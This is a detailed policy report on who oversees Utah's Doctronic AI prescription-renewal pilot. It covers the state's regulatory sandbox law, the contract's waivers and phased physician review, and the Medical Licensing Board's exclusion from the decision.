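# The dispute over who oversees Utah's Doctronic AI prescription-renewal pilot

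## Who regulated medicine and AI in Utah before the pilot

Since January 2026, an AI system made by Doctronic, a health technology company, has handled prescription renewals for Utah residents with chronic conditions. In a press release titled *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), the state's Department of Commerce called the pilot the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI take part legally in such decisions. Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which is made up mostly of physicians and physician assistants and advises the state on licensing, learned of the pilot only after it launched. On 20 April the board recommended in a letter that the state suspend the programme immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state refused the next day and has not suspended the pilot since. On 1 December, *Utah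 tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) described the pilot as still running under its agreement with the state. By then, the state's AI office had posted a draft law on clinical AI for the 2027 legislative session.

Whether the state needed the board's consent, or even its opinion, depends on two parts of the Utah Code. Title 58 governs licensed occupations and establishes the board. Chapter 13-72, which the legislature passed in 2024 as Senate Bill 149 (SB 149), lets the state temporarily relax rules for a company's AI product. Neither gives the board a veto, and chapter 13-72 does not mention licensing boards.

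### The Department of Commerce and its parts

Utah's Department of Commerce, whose executive director in April 2026 was Margaret Busse, handles both medical licensing and AI policy. Its Division of Professional Licensing (DOPL), directed by Mark Steinagel, issues licences and enforces licensing law for occupations ranging from medicine to the construction trades. SB 149 created the department's much newer Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (OAIP), led by Zach Boyd. The office's main job is to make and supervise agreements with AI companies.

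The Medical Licensing Board is affiliated with the Division. Its appointed members advise the Division, and it wrote its April letter on letterhead with the Division's street address, web address and telephone numbers.

Under section 58-1-201 of the Utah Code (2019), the department's executive director appoints the members of the licensing boards, after considering recommendations from the professions, and submits the names to the governor for confirmation. Under the *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), chapter 13-72 of the Utah Code, the executive director also appoints the head of the Office. So if a board objects to something the Division and the Office have agreed on, anyone it could appeal to inside the department also oversees the Office.

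### What the board may decide and what it may only recommend

The *Board* section of Utah's Medical Practice Act (Utah Code 58-67-201) gives the board 15 seats: seven for physicians and surgeons, two for osteopathic physicians (who are licensed under a separate act), one for a psychiatrist who has worked with a physician assistant, three for physician assistants, and two for members of the public. The Utah Department of Commerce's reply to the board, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), counted 14 members in April, so one seat was presumably vacant.

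Most of the board's duties come from the Utah Code's *Boards* section (58-1-202), which applies to nearly every board under Title 58. The only duty in that section that is plainly the board's own decision is approving and setting the passing score for applicants' examinations. Nearly everything else goes to the Division's director. The board makes recommendations on rules, statutory changes, policy and budgets. It screens applicants and recommends in writing whether to license them, renew their licences or reinstate them. It also helps the director set standards for supervising people in training. It can preside over a formal hearing only when the director designates it to, and it then issues a "recommended order". The Division makes the final decision on a licence.

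Under section 58-67-201, the board also "shall regulate" anesthesiologist assistants, osteopathic physicians and physician assistants. This duty covers people licensed in those three professions, not a prescribing program, although the wording could suggest executive power if read alone. The same section lets the board assign a member to help the Division review complaints about a licensee and to advise on the investigation. A complaint about one of Doctronic's own doctors might reach a board member that way, but a complaint about the software has no obvious path there because the software holds no licence.

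Under 58-1-202, the board may also tell the relevant legislative committee whether it supports a change to a licensing act. The legislature specified that this does not "require a board's approval to amend a practice act", so the board cannot block a change, even to the law governing its own profession.

Neither section lets the board stop a state programme or block an agreement that the Division has signed. Steinagel and Boyd accurately described the statute when they told the board in April that it serves "in an advisory capacity".

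The board's advice carries more weight in rulemaking. Parts of the Medical Practice Act direct the Division to act with the board. Under the licensing part of the Utah Code, for example, the Division decides "in collaboration with the board" which other examination sequences count as equivalent to Utah's own. If the state had allowed AI renewals by writing a new medical rule, the board could have expected to see a draft. The state instead used a regulatory mitigation agreement, a contract that lets one company's AI product operate under relaxed rules in return for safeguards and reporting. Clauses about collaborating on rules do not obviously apply to such a contract.

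### Why a renewal needs a licensed prescriber

In this programme, a renewal is a new authorisation for 30, 60 or 90 days of a medicine that a licensed clinician has already prescribed. Press coverage and the board's letter mostly call this a "refill". Legally, renewing a prescription is prescribing. Perrone (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, that state and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed medical professionals.

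A doctor's licence is evidence of training. For example, Utah requires doctors already licensed elsewhere in the United States or Canada to have practised for at least 6,000 hours in the five years before they apply and to have passed an accepted examination sequence. The licence also establishes who is responsible for a mistake. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) relays an account from *JAMA Internal Medicine* in which responsibility for an ordinary renewal rests with a named clinician who has a licence, a board and a malpractice insurer.

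The clinical argument for the restriction is that each renewal is an occasion to look at the patient again. In its April letter the board listed what it expects of the clinician:

- adjusting the dose where needed
- watching for side effects
- checking for contraindications (conditions that make the drug unsafe for this patient) and for interactions with newly added drugs
- making sure that the medicine still works

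Without that review, the board wrote, patients may stay on outdated or poorly chosen treatment for months or years. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the board, gave Perrone the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if the patient has developed a stomach ulcer. Nonalgorithmic points to two medicines on the pilot's list, levothyroxine for the thyroid and sacubitril-valsartan for heart failure, whose safe use requires blood tests and not just asking patients how they feel.

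The board gave no figures on how often the second look changes anything. Smith told Perrone that "many times" a patient's history or situation has changed after six months, which is one doctor's experience, though not an unusual one.

In the state's reply to the board, Steinagel and Boyd give the AI a very similar checklist: verify the medication, screen for new side effects, analyse interactions, confirm allergies, and evaluate whether the drug is still effective. The main item missing is the dose, because the AI may not change a treatment plan. The two sides disagree about whether working through such a list takes a licensed person's judgement. The state's web page for the pilot, Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, describes renewals as "routine, guideline-based" tasks, part of the administrative work that slows clinics down. The board wrote that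 each one requires "reassessment and clinical decision-making". A panel of physicians has little to contribute to a decision about automating clerical work, but if renewals are clinical, the state relaxed a rule close to the centre of the board's advisory role.

### SB 149 and the Learning Laboratory

Utah's governor signed SB 149 in March 2024, and it took effect that May. Much of the act concerns what businesses must disclose to consumers about their use of AI and who is liable when they use it, according to National Law Review's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* (2026). The act also created the Office and gave it a programme to run, the Artificial Intelligence Learning Laboratory. StateScoop's *Utah opens AI policy office, learning lab* reported that Boyd, at the launch, named regulatory mitigation agreements as one way the state would help businesses. People elsewhere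 usually call such a programme a regulatory sandbox.

The Learning Laboratory has a research purpose and a promotional one. The Office is to study the risks and benefits of AI, evaluate existing and proposed regulation with AI companies, recommend legislation, and encourage "responsible deployment" of the technology in the state. House Bill 320, the Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), in force since 6 May 2026, replaced the word "development" in the 2024 text with "responsible deployment". Under either wording, the same small office encourages companies to run trials and then judges the results. The legislature also added that participation is not a state endorsement and that the state is not responsible for harm arising from a participant's involvement.

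**What the Office may waive.** The chapter does not list which laws can or cannot be waived. It currently defines a regulatory mitigation agreement as one that permits a company to use its technology "despite a law or rule that might impede or interfere" with that use. The agreement may give the company time to fix a violation before penalties apply, reduce its fines, or set other terms suited to the product. The company must still follow any requirement that the agreement does not expressly waive or modify.

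That wording is broader than the definition in force when Utah signed with Doctronic. The original definition covered four kinds of terms: when a company might owe restitution to users, how long it had to cure a breach, any reduction in civil fines, and "other terms tailored to identified issues" of the technology. The first three deal with what happens after a violation, so permission to do something the licensing law otherwise forbids would have to fall under the fourth. Perhaps it does; the state has consistently described the programme as one that lets it waive requirements temporarily. But the explicit language about operating despite a law was not added until four months into the pilot.

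A company must show the Office that it has the technical expertise and money to run a test, a plan for monitoring the risks, and a trial of suitably limited size. It must also show potential consumer benefits that "may outweigh identified risks". This is a low bar for a medical product because the chapter does not require clinical evidence in advance. The Office "may" consult agencies and outside experts when judging whether a company qualifies, but it "shall" consult relevant agencies on the terms of the agreement. Those agencies are also parties to the agreement, and since House Bill 320 their heads must be the ones who enter into it.

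The Division is the obvious "relevant agency" for a product that renews prescriptions, and it is a party to the Doctronic agreement, along with the Office and the company. Nothing in chapter 13-72 requires the Division to consult the board that advises it. One could argue that the board is itself a "relevant agency", but that argument would have to start from section 63G-4-103, where the chapter gets its definition of "agency". The board did not make this argument in April, and its letter cites no statute. The legislature also did not add a role for licensing boards when it rewrote these sections of chapter 13-72 in 2026.

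The law let the Office consult outside experts at any stage, including the board's members. The Office chose to leave them out, which was lawful on the face of the chapter.

A first relief agreement may last at most 12 months. The Utah Code's *Program extension* (2026) section, as it stood at the time of the Doctronic agreement, let a company request one 12-month extension at least 30 days before the first term ended. House Bill 320 allows two extensions, which raises the maximum total length from two years to three.

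The Office may terminate a pilot agreement "at any time and for any reason", and the company has no property right in continuing. The 2024 text allowed the Office to "remove a participant" on the same terms. A request from the board would be reason enough if the Office chose to act on it. A company that breaks the law or the terms of its agreement also risks immediate removal and the ordinary civil and criminal penalties. The Office must audit each participant regularly. Every year, before 30 November, it reports to the legislature's Business and Labor Interim Committee on what it has learned and which agreements it has signed. The chapter gives nobody outside the Office an express power to end an agreement, though the legislature could change or repeal the chapter.

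Before its agreement with Doctronic, the Office signed the same kind of agreement in 2024 and 2025 with ElizaChat, for a mental-health app that schools can offer to teenagers, and with Dentacor, whose software helps diagnose certain dental conditions.

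## The October 2025 agreement: what was waived and who received which powers

The contract behind the pilot is between the Office, the Division and Doctronic. Zach Boyd signed for the Office and Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's chief executive, signed for the company on 23 October 2025. Mark Steinagel signed for the Division the next day. The state announced the pilot 74 days later, on 6 January 2026. In its April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board gave the announcement date as the date of the agreement, which suggests that its members still did not know when the contract was signed.

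The published text, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), is still headed "draft", although all three parties signed it. It has 14 sections of general terms, followed by three schedules. Schedule A lists the rules that the state relaxed. Schedule B is the proposal from Doctronic's application, which the parties adopted as the binding safety protocol. Schedule C is the formulary, the list of 192 medicines that the AI may renew.

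The agreement runs for 12 months from the last signature, so the first term was due to end around 24 October 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune, in *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs, physicians warn*, that the programme began in December, at least five weeks into the term, so Doctronic did not have a full year of patients in the first term.

Doctronic also agreed not to mention the contract in advertising or the media without the Office's written approval. No clause required the Office or the Division to tell the board about the contract.

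### Schedule A, clause by clause

**Permission to renew.** During the agreement's term, Doctronic's AI may send a licensed Utah pharmacist an authorisation to renew a prescription if the patient lives in Utah and the prescription has been verified. Boyd told Fierce Healthcare that this "would not be legally possible without the sandbox" (*Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*).

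Most of the other relief in Schedule A consists of commitments by the Division not to enforce particular laws. Those laws remain in effect, and the commitments bind only the Division.

**Unlicensed practice.** Utah Code's *Unlawful and unprofessional conduct* prohibits practising a licensed profession without a licence or issuing a prescription without the authority a licence confers. The Division agreed not to enforce these provisions against the use of Doctronic's AI. It also set aside a rule in the Utah Administrative Code against practising a regulated profession through a business that the Division has not properly licensed. This relief covers only the renewals described in Schedule B and lasts only as long as Doctronic keeps to the agreement.

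**Telehealth.** The Division will not enforce the state's telehealth rules against the AI if the AI meets the duties of a telehealth provider, with several exceptions. The duties come from Utah Code's *Scope of telehealth practice*, and the exceptions cover much of what that section requires before a provider may prescribe:

- A provider must establish a relationship with a new patient, show credentials, and make a diagnosis and check for contraindications before prescribing. The AI counts as compliant if it follows the workflow in Schedule B.
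- A provider may not prescribe solely on the basis of an online questionnaire, an email or a history supplied by the patient. The AI does not violate this ban if it follows the same workflow.
- A provider must know the medical resources near the patient. Following Schedule B's escalation rules is enough for the AI.
- A provider must keep medical records and make them available to the patient. The AI need not.
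- A provider must hold an active licence in good standing. This does not apply to the AI.

For the first three items, the state accepted the company's own procedure in place of the statutory standard. The AI consults a prescription database but gets most of its clinical information from the patient's answers. The drafters evidently saw a risk that relying on those answers would break the ordinary rule, so they included the exception for questionnaires.

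Some telehealth duties remain. The AI must meet the standards of practice that apply in traditional clinics, and a report must go to the patient's regular provider within two weeks unless the patient objects. Schedule B has no step for sending that report, so the duty exists only through the cross-reference to the telehealth statute. David Nau, a pharmacy professor, said in Drug Topics' *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026) that a patient's usual prescriber would not learn of a renewal without looking for it. If so, Doctronic is not meeting the reporting duty, which the state did not waive, but Nau raised this as a concern and not as a finding about actual cases.

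Nau also explained that a Doctronic physician's name stays on the prescription even in later phases, when the AI decides alone. Without protection, that physician could face discipline over a prescription that no human had assessed. The Division therefore agreed not to enforce certain provisions against a clinician who relies on the AI "solely by being the named prescriber" and who has no direct contact with the patient or another health care provider.

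The provisions cover a lot of ground. They include the general definition of unprofessional conduct, which extends to gross negligence and to prescribing without enough information to establish a diagnosis. They also include the specific sections for physicians, osteopathic physicians, physician assistants, nurses, psychologists, other mental-health professionals and naturopaths. The physicians' section, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Unprofessional conduct* (2026), covers matters such as using an assistant in ways that depart from the profession's recognised practices. (The contract misnumbers two of these sections as part of Title 59, but its links lead to the right ones in Title 58.)

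The word "solely" narrows the protection. On a strict reading, the Division could still discipline a physician who reviewed and approved a dangerous renewal in Phase 1, because that physician did more than appear on it by name. In Phase 3, a physician who was named on the same renewal but never saw it would be protected. The clause therefore matters more as human review declines.

Schedule A does not apply to Doctronic's other services, such as its $39 video visits with physicians. Any clinician who deals directly with a Utah patient by telehealth must be licensed, and the AI may not renew a medicine outside the formulary.

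### What the waiver does to the board's role in discipline

A board member can advise the Division when it investigates a complaint about a doctor's prescribing, and the director may designate board members to preside over a formal hearing. The Utah Administrative Code also lets the board's chair appoint the committee that reviews an emergency case against a member of the profession.

These board powers depend on the Division pursuing a case. Once the Division has agreed not to act against named prescribers, a board member has no investigation to advise on and the chair has no emergency committee to appoint. The agreement does not amend the board's powers, but it removes the cases in which the board would use them. It changes little for the software, which never held a licence.

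The Division can still act on other misconduct. If a Doctronic physician takes over an escalated request and speaks to the patient, the waiver no longer covers that physician, and the board can advise on a complaint in the usual way. Privacy, cybersecurity and disclosure laws still apply in full. Patients and every part of state government except the Division keep any right to sue. Doctronic must indemnify the Office and the Division against claims arising from its work.

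It is less clear who would pay an injured patient. Doctronic told Nolan that it carried a malpractice policy covering the AI, and Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* described the coverage as "contractual". But the signed agreement does not require malpractice insurance. According to Nau, Doctronic has acknowledged that it and its physicians are liable for problems the AI causes. Yet Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, noted that the company's terms of service disclaim liability for the system. The agreement preserves a patient's legal remedies against Doctronic but does not settle whether a court would uphold that disclaimer.

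Utah also could not waive federal law, and the contract requires Doctronic to follow it and obtain any federal permits it needs. Federal law does not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), though the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

### Who can change, end or extend the agreement

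The Office holds most of the powers under the contract.

| Power or information | Who holds or receives it |
|---|---|
| Changing Schedule B, including the workflow and phases | The Office's director, in writing, in consultation with the Division |
| Adding safeguards | The Office |
| Relaxing Doctronic's duties on reporting, disclosure or data security | The Office, in writing |
| Changing other terms | "Both Parties", in writing |
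| Ending the agreement early | The Office or Doctronic, at any time and for any reason |
| Granting an extension | The Office, at Doctronic's request |
| Monthly reports | The Office |
| Benchmark results | The Office and, under Schedule B, the "state medical board" |

The Division cannot end the agreement alone, even though the contract suspends the Division's enforcement powers. If Doctronic breaches its obligations, the Office may ask for a plan to fix the problem. If the Office finds the plan inadequate, the agreement becomes void and the Division may then "pursue normal administrative remedies". Arguably, the Division need not wait, since its waiver for unlicensed practice applies only while Doctronic complies, but the contract does not resolve this. The department's executive director oversees both agencies and could settle a disagreement between them.

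In its April reply to the board, the Utah Department of Commerce wrote that the Office had "absolute authority to modify or cancel" the pilot if it missed safety benchmarks. The Office's power to cancel is broader than that, because it needs no reason. Its power to modify is slightly narrower than the department claimed. The Office can rewrite the workflow or impose a new safeguard, but changing the general terms takes a document signed by "both Parties", although the contract has three. Still, the company has little reason to refuse a change, because the Office can remove it at any time.

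The agreement lets the Office relax Doctronic's duties, from cybersecurity to the monthly reports, because the section listing them opens with "Unless the Office determines otherwise in writing". The Utah Department of Commerce later disclosed on its web page for the pilot that the Office and the company had agreed to adjust the data collection, starting with core safety measures and leaving economic and public-health outcomes for later.

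Each monthly report must state how many requests the AI accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed. It must also include excerpts from a random sample of cases, with identifying details removed. Doctronic must report complaints and any adverse health outcome "of which Participant becomes aware", but the contract sets no deadline for doing so. It also sets no schedule for checking on patients after a renewal, so the company might never hear about some harms. A final report is due within 30 days of the agreement's end.

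On extensions, the contract follows the law as it stood at signing: Doctronic could ask once, for up to 12 more months.

### The "state medical board" in Doctronic's proposal

Neither the general terms nor Schedule A mentions the Medical Licensing Board. Schedule B refers twice to a "state medical board," both times in Doctronic's words.

In the introduction to its proposal, Doctronic said that starting with prescription renewals had several advantages, including that it "affords the state medical board the opportunity to learn from the experience" and to craft policies on such technology. The company also presented the project as a response to calls for collaboration between physicians, regulators and innovators from groups such as the Federation of State Medical Boards, a national association. Doctronic seems to have had in mind a board that makes policy, but Utah's board can only recommend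 it.

The second mention, in the part on case reviews, is more concrete: "Results of performance benchmarking will be shared with the state medical board." This is arguably an obligation, because the parties incorporated Schedule B into the contract. However, the sentence gives no date and does not identify who must send the results. The board was not a party to the contract and has no way under it to insist on receiving them.

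Both mentions put the board's involvement after the pilot had produced results. Still, anyone who read the proposal before signing would have seen that the company expected a medical board to be involved. The board cited neither passage in its April letter. The state replied by inviting the board to review agreement rates between the AI and physicians, information much like what Schedule B had already called for.

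### How a request moves through the system

Before discussing a renewal, Doctronic must tell the patient that they are dealing with AI, how it will use their data, and how to complain to the Office. The request then goes through six steps.

1. **Identity check.** The patient creates a free account and proves their identity through an outside service that meets a federal standard. The proposal names CLEAR or ID.me as the likely choice.
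2. **Photograph.** The patient uploads a picture of the pill bottle or an old prescription label. Software reads the drug, dose and prescribing details and matches the name to the verified identity.
3. **Surescripts query.** Doctronic checks Surescripts, a national electronic prescribing network, for a more recent prescription. If it finds one with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah.
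4. **Medical questions.** The AI asks what the medicine is for and whether it works. It also asks about side effects, symptoms, allergies, other drugs and supplements, recent illness, and whether the patient has had the appropriate laboratory tests.
5. **Decision.** The AI applies clinical guidelines and either approves the renewal or escalates the request to a physician. It must escalate complex cases, conflicting information and possible complications from the medicine.
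6. **Pharmacy.** An approved renewal goes to the patient's chosen pharmacy, with a label identifying it as AI-generated. The pharmacist may refer it to a Doctronic physician.

The patient can ask for a physician at any point. If an identity check fails or a photograph is unreadable, the patient gets a message that Doctronic cannot help and an email address for technical support, rather than a referral to a physician.

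The workflow does not require access to the patient's full medical record. In May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) addressed whether the state should make such access a condition of the pilot. The AI must escalate when complexity exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds", and patients may have only a limited number of renewals before seeing a clinician, but Schedule B does not specify the thresholds or the number of renewals.

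Doctronic agreed to pay all verification costs, with "no fee for the user". But in January, Medical Economics (2026) reported that the company charged $4 per renewal, which it said covered identity verification and retrieving medical records. The identity part of that fee seems inconsistent with Schedule B unless the Office had agreed to a change in writing.

In Schedule B, Doctronic calls renewals "repetitive administrative tasks" when explaining why a computer can take them over, but when explaining why the system is safe, it describes a medical history that "mirrors the clinical decision-making process a licensed physician would follow". The document the state signed therefore already described renewals as both clerical and clinical, the point on which the board and the state disagree.

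The main evidence in the proposal came from a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, whose authors included Doctronic's two founders. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan aligned with the clinician's in 99.2%. Doctronic later told Nolan that its system matches clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time, apparently the same figure. Urgent care usually involves a new complaint, whereas a renewal requires noticing what has changed in a long-running treatment. The study therefore provides little evidence of how often the AI would approve a renewal that a physician would refuse.

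### The three phases and their conflicting versions

Schedule B reduces human review in three phases. In Phase 1, a licensed physician reviews every AI decision for the first 250 patients before the renewal goes to the pharmacy. In Phase 2, physicians review every decision for the next 1,000 patients after the renewal has gone to the pharmacy. In Phase 3, they review 5 to 10% of renewals each month and analyse escalated cases every quarter. They also carry out a systematic review every year, although the contract lasts only 12 months.

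Schedule B lists benchmarks for each phase, including the AI's approval rate, its agreement rate with physicians and, from Phase 2, how often patients and pharmacists ask for a human. It doesn't set results the pilot must reach to move to the next phase. In April, the Utah Department of Commerce told the board that the company had to demonstrate "consistent safety" before moving on. The Office could impose that condition under its power to add safeguards, but the signed text has the pilot move from one phase to the next based on patient count.

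Published accounts disagree about the count and the later checks. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* matches the contract, but several others do not. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, published seven months into the pilot, repeated a looser version of Phase 2 than the signed one.

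| Account | Review before the renewal goes out | Later review |
|---|---|---|
| Signed agreement | First 250 patients | All decisions for the next 1,000 patients, then 5–10% of renewals monthly |
| Stanford Health Policy | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients |
| Fierce Healthcare, at launch | First 250 refills | 10% of cases, then random samples |
| Fierce Healthcare, seven months in | Physicians still involved; no number given | 10% of cases, then random samples |
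| Nolan | First 250 renewals per medication category | Random 10% sample |
| Sheppard Mullin | First 250 renewals per drug class | Sampling and audits |
| Medical Economics | First 250 decisions per drug class | The AI handles later renewals in that class alone |
| Drug Topics | First 250 requests | The AI decides independently; no sample size given |

Some of this is probably loose wording, since "patients" and "requests" are easy to confuse, although one patient may request several renewals. Drug Topics also lists the state's agreement with another company, Legion Health, as its source. The per-class version is harder to dismiss because Nolan's account draws on an interview with Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder. The company may have planned a stricter start than the contract required, or the Office may have approved a change.

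Schedule C sorts its medicines into nine classes, so 250 renewals in each would require 2,250 prior reviews. Under the signed contract, Phase 1 could end without a physician having reviewed any renewals from one of the smaller classes. The signed contract is stricter in Phase 2, when it requires physicians to check every decision for the 1,000 patients rather than a 10% sample.

### A request to renew apixaban

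Apixaban, a blood thinner, was ninth on the original formulary, which predated the state's drug restrictions. It is in a class of five medicines that prevent clots, with aspirin, clopidogrel, rivaroxaban and ticagrelor. Suppose a woman in rural Utah takes it for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to clots. Since her last prescription, she has developed a stomach ulcer, the complication that the board's chair, Alan Smith, cited as an example of why blood thinners need a second look.

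She can stop the process by declining to continue or asking for a physician. If the identity check fails or the software cannot read her pill bottle, Doctronic turns her away. If her cardiologist has recently changed the dose, the Surescripts query should show the change, and the case should go to a clinician. The query might not detect an ulcer that did not lead to a new apixaban prescription.

The outcome then depends largely on the questions. If she reports the ulcer, or symptoms that suggest one, the AI should escalate the request to a physician, who decides. If she does not know about the ulcer or does not think to mention it, the AI may find the renewal appropriate, and the next step depends on the pilot's phase.

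In Phase 1, a physician must approve the renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. This is the strongest check, but the physician reviews what the AI has collected, and the contract does not require a conversation with the patient. A good reviewer might notice that the history is incomplete and ask for more, but one who trusts it has no obvious way to discover the ulcer.

In Phase 2, the renewal goes straight to the pharmacy. A physician still reviews it afterward, but Schedule B sets no deadline for the review and no procedure for recalling a prescription, so the patient may already be taking the tablets by then. The Utah Department of Commerce told the board that the review would come "soon after" the renewal, but did not say how soon.

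In Phase 3, the monthly sample would include 5 to 10% of renewals. A physician would probably never look at a patient's renewal unless someone escalated it.

The pharmacist is the last person who can intervene before the patient receives her medicine, and this check does not weaken in later phases. The label shows that an AI issued the renewal, and the pharmacist can refer it to a Doctronic physician. The pharmacist might well do so if the patient's record also shows a new ulcer medicine. Her cardiologist has no role in the workflow but should receive a report within two weeks under the part of telehealth law that the state did not waive.

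The Office could have prevented the request by ordering Doctronic to stop renewing apixaban, and it could end the pilot if the case became known. The Division has no separate power over an individual renewal that complies with the agreement. The board cannot stop the request at any step.

If a patient bleeds, she can complain to the Office and sue Doctronic. In Phase 1, the Division could investigate the physician who approved the renewal, and a board member could advise on the case. In Phase 3, the Division has agreed to take no action if the physician's only involvement was being listed as the prescriber.

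## January to March 2026: the launch, its supervisors and the board's exclusion

Doctronic opened the renewal service to patients in mid-December 2025, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some debate* (2026). The public heard about it about three weeks later, on 6 January 2026, when the Utah Department of Commerce issued a press release and Politico published a report, which Becker's Hospital Review relayed in *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

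Alan Smith, who chairs the Utah Medical Licensing Board, told Perrone that he and his colleagues learned of the pilot from news reports of its launch. The board's April letter is consistent with this. Margaret Busse, the department's executive director, who appoints the board's members, had spoken to Politico for its story.

### An announcement of autonomous prescribing

In its release, the Utah Department of Commerce called the pilot a "partnership" and wrote that Doctronic would become "the first AI to legally prescribe routine refills". It argued that renewals make up roughly 80% of all medication activity and that delays leave patients without their medicines. It promised that the Office would evaluate the system's safety and that the findings would be public. The release quoted Busse, both of Doctronic's founders and Kirk Cullimore, the state senator who sponsored SB 149, but did not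 mention the board.

The release also left out that, in Phase 1, a physician had to approve every renewal before it went to a pharmacy. Becker's described the programme as working "without physician involvement", which was wrong for the stage the pilot had reached. Board members who relied on the early coverage could easily have been more alarmed than the contract justified, and the department was partly to blame.

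The word "partnership" was also hard to reconcile with the contract, which provides that the agreement is not a state endorsement or approval of Doctronic's technology. About three months into the pilot, the department added a statement to its web page that the state "does not endorse or promote any particular product".

Melanie Hall, the department's spokesperson, cited Doctronic's own data as evidence that the system worked. The AI's prescription recommendations matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases in that data, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). The figure apparently came from Doctronic's study of urgent-care visits, not from renewals. That study's figure was 99.2%, which Deseret News described that week as data the company had shared with regulators.

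Doctors and advocates disagreed about how much the launch mattered. Managed Healthcare Executive reported in March that the Utah Academy of Family Physicians had "significant concerns" and saw a willingness to proceed "without the necessary guardrails". Robert Steinbrook of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, called the programme a dangerous first step. But N. Lance Downing, a physician at Stanford, thought the AI's task was neither especially risky nor impressive. Downing worried more about what the company was optimising for if it also sold its service to insurers, and about whether poorer patients would get the AI while richer ones kept their doctors.

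### Doctors' roles in the pilot

The programme's supervisors, the people who advised the state before launch and the reviewers of individual renewals had quite different powers, so whether doctors oversaw the pilot depends on what counts as oversight.

| Job | Who did it | Were they doctors? | What they could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising the programme | The Office, with the Division; Perrone describes a five-member panel | None on the panel | The Office could add safeguards, change the workflow or end the pilot |
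| Advising before launch | "Several medical professionals", and pharmacists for the formulary; no names published | Probably some | Suggest changes |
| Reviewing renewals | Physicians working for Doctronic | Yes | Approve or refuse each renewal in Phase 1 |

Doctronic's physicians could stop a bad renewal, which was the most direct protection a patient had. But they worked for the company under review, and the contract gave them no authority over the programme. Their presence therefore didn't address the board's complaint that nobody had consulted it about whether to run the pilot or on what terms.

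### The five-member panel

In July, Perrone wrote that a "five-member board of AI specialists, none of whom are doctors" was overseeing the programme. The story does not name the members or explain how they make decisions. The contract gives no role to such a panel. The statute that created the Office, which FindLaw reproduces, puts a single director in charge of its management and operations.

Perrone was most likely describing the Office's own staff. According to the story, the panel's members say they have put numerous safeguards in place, and under the contract the Office is the body that can order new ones. The staff also match the description of a panel without doctors. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Meet the Staff* lists nine people and shows no medical degree for any of them. Zach Boyd, the director, is an applied mathematician on leave from Brigham Young University.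 Alice Schwarze, who co-leads research, specialises in mathematical models of social systems. Their colleagues' backgrounds include law, public policy, software and finance.

The difference between nine and five may reflect a change in the size of the staff. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 18 June list six people from the Office among the guests. One was a legal intern, Keri Jensen, and the other five were Boyd, Schwarze, Cam Bronson, Courtney Rae and Grace Wingate. That matches Perrone's number, less than three weeks before the story appeared. The match could be a coincidence, since the minutes list only the staff who attended, and "AI specialists" would be a loose description of Rae, who runs stakeholder outreach and used to work in private wealth management.

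If the panel was the staff, it had no powers separate from the Office's, and the decisions formally belonged to Boyd's office, which consulted the Division on some. The panel cannot have been the Office's network of outside clinical advisers, because that network includes many doctors.

In the early months, the Office relied heavily on information from Doctronic to supervise the pilot. About three months after launch, the Utah Department of Commerce said that the Office had received two monthly reports from the company, and that neither Doctronic nor the public had told it of a serious safety incident. The department added that the Office could require changes if it saw risks that warranted them.

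### The review before launch

Mark Steinagel, who directs the Division, and Boyd wrote in the Utah Department of Commerce's April reply to the board that "several medical professionals" had rigorously reviewed the pilot before launch. They said the reviewers had suggested a large number of substantive changes, many of which the state adopted. They added that the Office consults practising specialists in the field, public-health experts and regulators on any healthcare product.

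The claim is meaningful and nothing published contradicts it, but it is hard to check. Steinagel and Boyd did not name the reviewers, give their specialties or say how many there were beyond "several". They also did not say whether the reviewers held Utah licences or which suggestions the state turned down.

The anonymity may simply be the Office's policy. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Call for Reviewers* (2026) invited clinicians to assess proposals as unpaid volunteers and promised to keep their identities confidential unless they asked for credit. Reviewers would read 20 to 50 pages and respond within about a week, typically in a meeting with the Office's research staff. They did not need to submit written comments or hold a Utah licence.

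The Office issued this call after it had signed with Doctronic, so the earlier reviewers may have worked under different terms. If the terms were similar, there may be few written records of what the reviewers thought of the pilot. The call also listed primary care and family medicine among the areas where the Office particularly needed help. Those are the fields closest to routine renewals of chronic medicines, and Smith is a family physician.

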